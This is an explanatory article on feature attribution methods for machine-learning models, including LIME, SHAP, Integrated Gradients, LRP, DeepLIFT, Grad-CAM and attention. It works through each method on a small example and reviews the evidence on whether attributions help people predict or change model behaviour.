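# Feature attribution methods and the evidence that they help people predict or change model behaviour

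## What a feature attribution is and what it promises

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. These parts are called features, and a feature can be a word in a text, a pixel or patch in an image, or a column in a table. A heatmap of the scores drawn over an image or a text is called a saliency map. Attribution methods belong to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make complex models understandable to people. The best known, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, date from 2016 and 2017 and are still popular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes attribution methods as scalable and widely used for explanation and debugging.

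### Genuine and fake hotel reviews

A program that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake is a convenient example. Ott and colleagues (2011) began the dataset in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They took real reviews of popular Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to invent others. The collection later grew to 1,600 reviews, half of them genuine. People are poor at telling the two kinds apart. Ott and colleagues gave 160 reviews to three judges and could not rule out that two of the three were guessing. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports human accuracy of 57% for fake praise and 61% for fake complaints.

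Machine-learning models do much better. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained two models on these reviews, using an algorithm that adjusted each model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the known labels as closely as possible. The simpler model, a logistic regression, learns one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It reached 87.8% accuracy. The other, BERT, is a neural network for language with many millions of internal numbers, and it reached 89.8%.

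Given a new review, either model labels it genuine or fake and gives a confidence. One review in the study complains about rude staff and a dusty room, and mentions in passing that the guest had come with family. The model predicted "fake" with about 98% confidence. An attribution method then scored the words, and the screen highlighted the ones that mattered most, including "My" and "family". Arora and colleagues tentatively suggest that fake reviews tend to mention outside circumstances instead of details about the hotel, an idea few people would have reached from the review alone.

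In symbols, the review is a list of features x₁ to x_d and the model's output is f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a list of d numbers, one for each feature, that divides the credit or blame for f(x) among them. Contributions have to be measured against a baseline, which is a reference input such as a blank text, an average input or a sample from the training data. Some methods have a property called completeness, which means that their scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In an invented example, the model outputs a 0.98 probability of "fake" for the review and 0.50 for a blank page, so the scores from such a method must add up to 0.48. The method might give 0.20 to "My", 0.15 to "family", −0.05 to "dusted" (which would then count as evidence of a genuine review) and 0.18 to the other words combined.

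The division is easy for a logistic regression because we can read the weights directly. BERT has no such weights, and a word's contribution depends on the words around it. The 0.48 can therefore be split in more than one defensible way, which is a large part of why so many methods exist.

Feature attribution is often confused with data attribution. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, whereas data attribution, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) explains, looks for the training examples that influenced a prediction. Feature scores are also often misread as forecasts of what happens when somebody changes the input, but a score of 0.15 for "family" does not guarantee that deleting the word will lower the model's output by 0.15. Sarpong and Commey point out that most methods compute an association relative to a chosen reference, and that reading the result as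 a causal effect requires assumptions that researchers rarely state.

The highlights on a single review are a local explanation, which covers one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of a rejected loan applicant, who wants the reasons for one decision, and a scientist studying galaxy formation, who wants the general pattern. For the hotel reviews, a global explanation could be a list of the words that push BERT towards "fake" wherever they appear. Arora and colleagues produced a global explanation by training a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one, and reading its weights. Local and global explanations can disagree, because a word that matters across the collection may have no effect in a particular review.

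### What people are supposed to gain

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates the promise of feature attribution with a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can use their knowledge of flu to judge whether to rely on the prediction. The same reasoning applies to a model as a whole. The paper describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of messages held back from training. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had found a shortcut, a feature that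 predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

The claim is that attributions help people understand a model well enough to decide when to trust it and how to repair it. Understanding is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually test whether people who have seen explanations can predict the model's behaviour or change it.

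In simulation, a person predicts the model's output. In forward simulation, the person reads a new review and guesses whether the model will label it fake, whether or not the review really is fake. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a review with its explanation, then guesses the model's output for an altered version, for example one with "My husband and I" shortened to "We".

The other is manipulation, which means editing an input or adjusting the model itself so that the output changes as intended. For example, someone might reword a hotel review until the model is less confident that it is fake. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed simulation as a test, also described a counterfactual version in which people say what must change to produce a desired output. That version is close to manipulation.

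A person can sometimes change a model's behaviour without being able to predict it. Arora and colleagues argue that simulating a model is difficult after only a few examples, because a person has to know how all the evidence combines. Knowing two or three words that sway the model may still be enough to change its output.

### Convincing and faithful

Highlights can also persuade people of things that are false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. Faithfulness, which other writers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A heatmap of the dusty-room review that highlighted "rude" and "dusted" would look sensible to most readers even if the model had relied on "my" and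 "family", odd as those words look.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning, the judge is worse off than with an explanation that looks like nonsense.

They also describe an imaginary system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking heatmaps, and their decisions improve, even though every heatmap is false by design. Better human performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, and studies have to test faithfulness separately. Comparing highlights with the words that people would have marked has a similar problem. Hase and Shen, in a review of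 70 papers on interpretability, note that this measures plausibility and may reward deceptive methods.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the model it explains, so it always loses something, and users need to know whether it is faithful enough for their purpose. Both definitions are still in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns a much newer kind of explanation tool, adopts them along with the idea of degrees.

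### Tests with experts, with laypeople and with nobody

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of evaluating an explanation into three levels, a scheme still used in the literature. They call the most demanding level application-grounded, meaning that the intended users do their real task with the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the experimenters count errors found or diagnoses improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a good comparison is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Such studies test what matters, which is whether the explanation helps people do their work, but they are slow and expensive because experts' time is scarce.

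Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations or predict a model's output. The experiment with hotel reviews is of this type, with crowd workers standing in for the moderators or travellers who might one day use such a classifier. This kind of evaluation is cheaper and allows tighter control, but its results have to be extrapolated from the simple task to the real one.

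Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula instead of human participants. A typical test deletes the highest-scoring words one by one and records how fast the model's confidence falls, on the reasoning that removing words that matter should lower it. This costs almost nothing, and a laboratory can run it thousands of times. But Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the type of explanation. A formula that nobody has checked against human performance may measure something that makes no difference to anyone.

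For the two levels that involve people, the result depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose that participants who saw highlights correctly predict the hotel model's output 60% of the time. Half the reviews are genuine, so coin-flipping would score about 50%, but beating that score doesn't show that the highlights helped. Participants also had their own hunches, and they saw the model's actual outputs during practice, from which they could have learned without any highlights. In the study by Arora and colleagues, they could also reword a review and see how the model's confidence changed. Testing whether the highlights helped requires a no-explanation control, a group that does the same task with the same feedback but never sees an explanation. If that group also scores 60%, the highlights added nothing. The control can also show harm, if the group with explanations scores lower.

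### Many methods, few tests

Arora and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had proposed "hundreds of techniques" for attributing predictions to features, and that surprisingly little work tested whether these improve people's understanding. Later writers often repeat the figure, but it is imprecise. Arora and colleagues cite four examples and give no count, while Hase and Shen refer to dozens, as do Sarpong and Commey in 2026. The count depends largely on whether each variant of a method is treated as a new one.

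The shortage of tests is better documented. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few well-chosen examples that looked right. About 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts, so about one paper in twenty tested its method with domain experts, the most demanding kind of test.

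Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a far lower number. Of 18,254 papers, 128 (0.7%) had tested an explanation with people. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because they searched only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and so missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the body. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to just 7%. Many of the 128 studies did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable.

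The most recent figures come from *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that surveyed both explainability research and the people who use it. For the research, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% reported some test of faithfulness, and 11% ran a user study. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18%, compared with 31% for concept-based explanations, which describe a model in terms of ideas people recognise, and 19% for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

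Using a language model to read the papers can introduce errors. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, but with so few checks the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. The model also recorded only what papers claim, so a weak faithfulness test counts as much as a good one. The figure for user studies is probably the more reliable of the two, since it stays between 9% and 11% in all six conference editions they examined.

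To study practice, they questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Attribution was by far the most common type of method in this group, used by 24 of the 34 (70.6%) through 16 different techniques. Respondents had mostly chosen their methods because they were easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind them. Of the respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The most common check, also at 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Yet 44.1% said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately.

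Those ratings may be accurate, since a person can benefit from a tool without knowing how to verify it, but they are weak evidence. With only 34 respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage by about three points, and 70.6% of the respondents worked in academia. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The ratings also cover every kind of explanation method in the survey, not just attribution. They rely on respondents' memories, and there were no comparable projects done without explanations to compare them with.

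## How the main methods compute their scores

Two methods can both claim to measure how much the word "family" contributed to a prediction and still give it different scores. The reasons are easiest to see on a function small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂).

The model adds x₁ to twice x₂ and caps the total at 1. For hotel reviews, x₁ could be 1 if the review contains "My" and 0 otherwise, x₂ could be defined the same way for "family", and the output could be a score for how fake the review looks. The input is (1, 1), a review with both words, and the baseline is (0, 0), a review with neither. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two words. A review with only one of the words also scores 1, since f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 1.

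### Plain gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. Training a neural network already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them for every feature at once, in a single backward pass through the network. The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, or its size without the sign, as the score:

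φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, much as a logistic regression multiplies each word's weight by its count. Another, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which makes image heatmaps less speckled.

At the input (1, 1), the total x₁ + 2·x₂ is 3, far above the cap, so a tiny change to either feature leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and the scores are (0, 0). Researchers call this problem saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a very similar two-input network.

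This can happen even when the function is not completely flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), where moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993 but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Classifier probabilities flatten in the same way near 0 and 1. Explaining the logit, the model's raw score before conversion into a probability, avoids that source of flatness, although layers inside the network can still saturate.

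### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed to fix saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In practice, software takes between 20 and 300 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved.

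In the example, the point at fraction α along the line is (α, α), where x₁ + 2·x₂ equals 3α. The gradient is (1, 2) for the first third of the line, until the output reaches its cap, and (0, 0) after that. The average gradient is therefore (1/3, 2/3). Each feature changes by 1 along the line, so these averages are also the scores.

These add up to 1, the whole difference in output. The total would be the same along any path from the baseline to the input, just as a climber gains the same height by any path up a hill. The split between features, however, depends on the path. If x₁ went from 0 to 1 before x₂ changed, x₁ would get a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values in the input and the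 baseline.

The user chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input for which the prediction is close to zero, such as a black image. With a black baseline, black pixels in the input always score 0, even if the model relies on them, because they are the same in both images. For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with zeros. The points between this baseline and the input don't correspond to real words.

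### Occlusion

Occlusion removes a feature and measures how much the output changes:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

For images, the usual procedure is to slide a grey patch across the picture and record how much the class score drops at each position. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works even when the model's internals are hidden, but it requires one model run for each feature or patch.

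For the example, f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0, so the scores are again (0, 0), this time because the two words are redundant. Either "My" or "family" alone is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing one word at a time doesn't reveal that the output depends on the pair. Redundancy is common in text, where a review may contain several signs of the same opinion.

### LIME's local linear fit

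LIME also removes features, but in random combinations. The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues has four steps for a text classifier:

1. Make a few thousand copies of the text, each with a random number of randomly chosen words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
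4. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d to the outputs, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, by minimising the weighted squared error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients φᵢ are the scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of important words and fits coefficients only for those. For images, it scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels and removes a patch by turning it grey. On 2016 hardware, explaining a prediction with 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

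The example has only four combinations, and the output is 0 when neither word is present and 1 otherwise. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best fit is g = 1/4 + z₁/2 + z₂/2, and the scores are (1/2, 1/2). The fit isn't exact, since g is 1.25 for the full review and 0.25 for the empty one.

LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives to versions of the review that are further from the original. If the full review has a weight of 1, the reviews with one word missing 1/2 each, and the empty review 1/4, the scores are (1/3, 1/3). As the weight of the empty review shrinks towards zero, the scores approach (0, 0), the same as occlusion's.

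Ribeiro and colleagues name two other limits. Turning patches on and off cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. A straight-line fit also fails if the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, although a large fitting error gives some warning of this.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the winnings of a game fairly among players who cooperate. Applied to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Suppose that the features arrive one at a time in some order, and that each receives credit for the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

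φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here S runs over every group of features without i, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The words "My" and "family" can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each word scores 1/2. One word has twice the other's weight inside the function, but this doesn't affect the scores because either word alone brings the output to its cap.

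The difficulty is cost, since the number of groups doubles with each extra feature. Twenty features give about a million groups, and a 200-word review gives more than any computer could try. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a set of ways to estimate these values. Their best-known estimator, KernelSHAP, has the same form as LIME, with a linear fit to on/off combinations, but uses the weights

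π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |z|)·|z|·(d − |z|) ],

where |z| is the number of features present and C(d, |z|) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty input, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every combination included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a later algorithm, computes exact values quickly for models built from decision trees.

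Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only scores of LIME's additive form with three properties. The scores and the constant φ₀ must add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. This is a strong argument for Shapley values over LIME's own weights, which Lundberg and Lee call heuristic. But the theorem holds for any definition of v(S), so it doesn't determine which one to use.

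It also does not settle whether to use Shapley values or Integrated Gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because the smaller input sets the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

### Passing relevance backwards: LRP and DeepLIFT

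Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, until the shares reach the input. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ)·Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i sent to it, meaning i's activation times the weight of the connection. The rule conserves relevance, so each layer's total equals the output. If a single neuron computes the example function, it receives 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, and its relevance of 1 divides into (1/3, 2/3).

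The basic rule becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, and researchers have added other rules to stabilise it or to favour positive contributions. Transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's language models, need further rules because they contain operations that the original method did not cover. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses one such set, AttnLRP, which keeps the conservation law. LRP is thus a family of methods, and users have to choose which rules to apply. For models trained on single-cell data, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes choosing the combination of rules for each architecture based on results from a faithfulness test.

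*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient × input when all of a network's activation functions are piecewise linear. Sarpong and Commey state narrower conditions, requiring a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, with no added constants and one LRP rule used throughout.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, compares two runs of the network, one on the input and one on a reference. For each neuron, it divides the difference in output between the runs by the difference in input, and uses this ratio, Δy/Δx, where a gradient method would use the slope. A single backward pass then combines the ratios into a score for each feature. In the example, the uncapped total differs by 3 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/3. Of the difference of 3, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2, so their scores are 1/3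 and 2/3.

This result depends on how the network computes the function. Suppose another network caps 2·x₂ at 1, adds x₁, then caps the sum at 1. For non-negative inputs, such as word counts, its outputs are the same as the first network's. The inner cap reduces the difference in 2·x₂ from 2 to 1, and the outer cap reduces the difference in the sum from 2 to 1. DeepLIFT's scores for this network are (1/2, 1/2), whereas Integrated Gradients still gives (1/3, 2/3).

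Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with identical outputs should receive identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance. They found that DeepLIFT and LRP lack it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this finding and says that SHAP has the property. Sarpong and Commey count the standard rules as having it too, which is hard to reconcile with the two networks above. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Somebody studying the inner workings of one network may want scores that reflect how it was built, but such scores are of little use to somebody who only wants to predict its outputs.

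### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map k a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the map's Z positions, and adds up the weighted maps:

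αₖ = (1/Z)·Σ_{i,j} ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j),  heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at position (i, j). The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence in favour of the class. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, which makes Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. Averaging the gradient over the whole map can also assign credit to the wrong places if a pattern counts in favour of the class in one part of the image and against it in another. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging for this reason. Grad-CAM can't be applied to the example function, which has no feature maps.

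### Attention weights

In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) repeatedly gathers information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model already computes them, so a heatmap of them takes little extra computation. A method called attention rollout combines the weights from a transformer's many layers by averaging each layer's table of weights with the identity matrix (which represents information that skips the layer) and multiplying the results together.

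Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights count as an explanation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two sides. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation, and that attention can be one plausible account of a prediction without being the only one.

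Raw attention has clear weaknesses as a measure of contribution. An attention weight is a token's share of the mix, but a large share of a small quantity may change very little, and information also reaches the output by routes that bypass attention. A classifier's attention weights are also the same for every class, so they can't show that a word counted for "fake" and against "genuine". For these reasons, recent methods mostly combine attention with gradients or relevance rules.

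### Five choices behind the scores

All of the arithmetic above is correct, yet the same prediction has received scores of (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2). Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that each method makes, often without stating them:

- **Absence.** What does the model see when a feature is "missing"? In the example it saw a 0.
- **Reference.** What is the prediction compared with? With a baseline of (1, 0), a review that already contains "My", the output is 1 before "family" appears. There is nothing left to explain, and the scores from both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values become (0, 0).
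- **Path.** By what route does the input change from the baseline to its actual value? The straight line gives (1/3, 2/3). Shapley values average over routes that switch on one feature at a time.
- **Neighbourhood.** Which altered inputs count, and how much? LIME's scores moved between (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) as the weights changed.
- **Conservation.** What quantity must the scores preserve? LRP preserves the output itself, DeepLIFT preserves the difference from the reference, and plain gradients preserve nothing.

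Many published methods change one of these choices in an older method. Expected Gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the training data, and Guided Integrated Gradients takes a path that avoids stretches where the gradient is misleading. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and is weak evidence about the model. Their conclusion fits the example well. Researchers have also measured wide disagreement on real models, where it is much harder to tell which choice caused it.

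### Marginal and conditional absence

Most models cannot accept a blank, so a method has to put something in place of a missing feature. Marginal absence, also called interventional, fills the gap with values taken from other examples and ignores the features that remain:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′) ],

where x_S are the features that are present and X′ are random replacement values for the rest. Conditional absence fills the gap with values that are likely given the features that remain:

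v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Marginal and conditional absence give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but can give different values otherwise. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data, with half of the examples (0, 0) and half (1, 1). The average output is 1/2 and the output at (1, 1) is 1, so the Shapley values there must sum to 1/2. With marginal absence they are (1/2, 0). With conditional absence they are (1/4, 1/4), because learning x₂ reveals x₁. This gives x₂ credit even though the model never uses it. Marginal absence avoids this, but it requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data and on which a complex model may behave strangely.

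Researchers have argued for each side, and the better choice depends on the reader's goal. Marginal scores suit someone who plans to change x₂ and needs to know that this won't affect the output, while conditional scores suit someone who can see only x₂ and wants to guess the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional absence, then assumed that features are independent to make the computation manageable, which makes the scores marginal. A published "SHAP value" can therefore be either kind unless the paper specifies which.

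### Which methods are complete and linear

A method may satisfy linearity as well as completeness (scores that add up to the change from the baseline). Linearity means that if a model's output is a·f₁ + b·f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are two other models, its attribution should be a times the attribution for f₁ plus b times the attribution for f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble that combines several models' outputs by weighted vote. Each feature's score for the ensemble should be the weighted sum of its scores in the individual models.

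| Method | Scores in the example | Complete? | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | No | Yes, if signs are kept |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | Only for linear models | Yes |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | No | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | Yes | Yes |
| LIME, equal weights | (1/2, 1/2) | Not in general | Only with a fixed set of words |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | Yes | Yes |
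| DeepLIFT | (1/3, 2/3) or (1/2, 1/2), depending on the network | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Same as DeepLIFT | Yes, for the whole output | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Does not apply | No | Only before the final ReLU |

The last two columns mostly follow Sarpong and Commey, who list LIME and Grad-CAM as satisfying linearity without these conditions. The conditions are needed because LIME may select different words for a sum of two models than for either model alone, and Grad-CAM discards negative values that could have cancelled against positive ones from the other model.

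Complete scores are not necessarily accurate. In the example, (1/3, 2/3), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) all add up to 1, so completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided between the features. Scores from incomplete methods can add up to more than the output. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. Some impossibility theorems about feature attribution apply specifically to methods that are both complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

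### What changes for language models

A hotel-review classifier processes a few hundred words and gives one answer. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) points out that a large language model may process hundreds of thousands of tokens. Such a model also generates its answer one token at a time. Removing each input token in turn then takes a lot of computation, and a heatmap over so many tokens is hard to read.

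Some methods therefore score larger units. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes context attribution, which scores each part of the material supplied with a question, such as a retrieved document or an earlier turn of the conversation. ContextCite (2024) works much like LIME. It removes random sets of sentences, records how the probability of the original response changes, and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead trains a separate surrogate model on sentences from prompts and responses, so that explaining a response requires no further calls to the language model. The paper's reason for scoring sentences is that single tokens are ambiguous outside a sentence. However, a sentence-level score can't show which word in the sentence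 mattered. The surrogate's scores also describe observed associations, and the paper does not present them as a causal model.

Attribution is harder for generated text because the model's input includes words it has already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". When the model writes "noir", its input includes both the prompt and "Le chien est". If all of this text can receive credit, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both maps are correct answers to different questions.

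Nguyen therefore asks researchers to state the quantity they are explaining, what they hold fixed, which part of the output they are explaining, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. He measured the effect of the last choice with Integrated Gradients on 120 factual questions put to OLMoE, a small open model. The model's earlier tokens received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, standing instructions 10%, and formatting tokens 36%. When he held the model's earlier tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

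If a summary contained an invented fact, the first kind of map would give most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the source document did not contribute to the error.

Attribution scores also depend on which measure of the model's output they are computed for. Nguyen compared scores for a token's logit, its probability and the logarithm of its probability. The rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These results come mostly from one attribution method and one model, with answers of at most 16 tokens, so the exact figures may not carry over to long responses.

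Completeness can fail as well, because its proof assumes a function without jumps. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router switches between sub-networks and the output jumps, which gradients do not capture. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change, and using more steps did not reliably reduce it. Holding the router's choices fixed cut the gap to 17%.

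Several methods from 2026 target language models directly. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, update the plain gradient. Their score for the token at position t is

Influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖,

where Jₜ is the table of gradients that links the token's embedding to the model's final internal state, and v is the direction in that state that the user cares about. One choice of v measures influence on a particular next word. Another measures influence on the whole distribution of possible next words, which suits translation, where several words may be equally good, and a third measures influence on the model's confidence. Each needs only one backward pass. In one demonstration on a small Llama model, the prediction that a person was "liberal" traced back to the word "Columbia", and "conservative" traced back to "the South". The scores are sizes without signs, so they cannot show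 that a token counted against a word. They are also still local gradients and would be zero for the capped function.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to recover what gradients miss. They score token i as

Attrᵢ = Mᵢ × (β·Sᵢ + γ·Iᵢ).

Mᵢ measures how much information can flow from the token to the predicted word through the attention layers. Sᵢ measures curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes, and Iᵢ measures how far the predicted distribution shifts when the token is masked. The user sets the weights β and γ. Curvature can reveal influence where the gradient is zero, but not always. The example function is flat around (1, 1), so its curvature is also zero there, and masking one word at a time changes nothing. Both terms in the bracket would therefore be zero.

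The method of Shilpika and colleagues is a form of occlusion with conditional absence. It compares the probability of the response r given the full prompt p with its probability when one token is unknown:

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p without token i) ].

To compute the lower term, it considers every token that could fill the gap and weights each by its probability under the language model, given the words before and after. The prompt keeps its length and the replacements are plausible in context, which avoids the ungrammatical inputs that plain deletion creates. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, which are easy to get when the model runs on the user's own computer but not always available through a company's chatbot. Like occlusion, the method removes one token at a time, so it can miss redundancy. If a prompt contains the same instruction twice, each copy may score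 close to zero.

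## Three views of what attributions are worth

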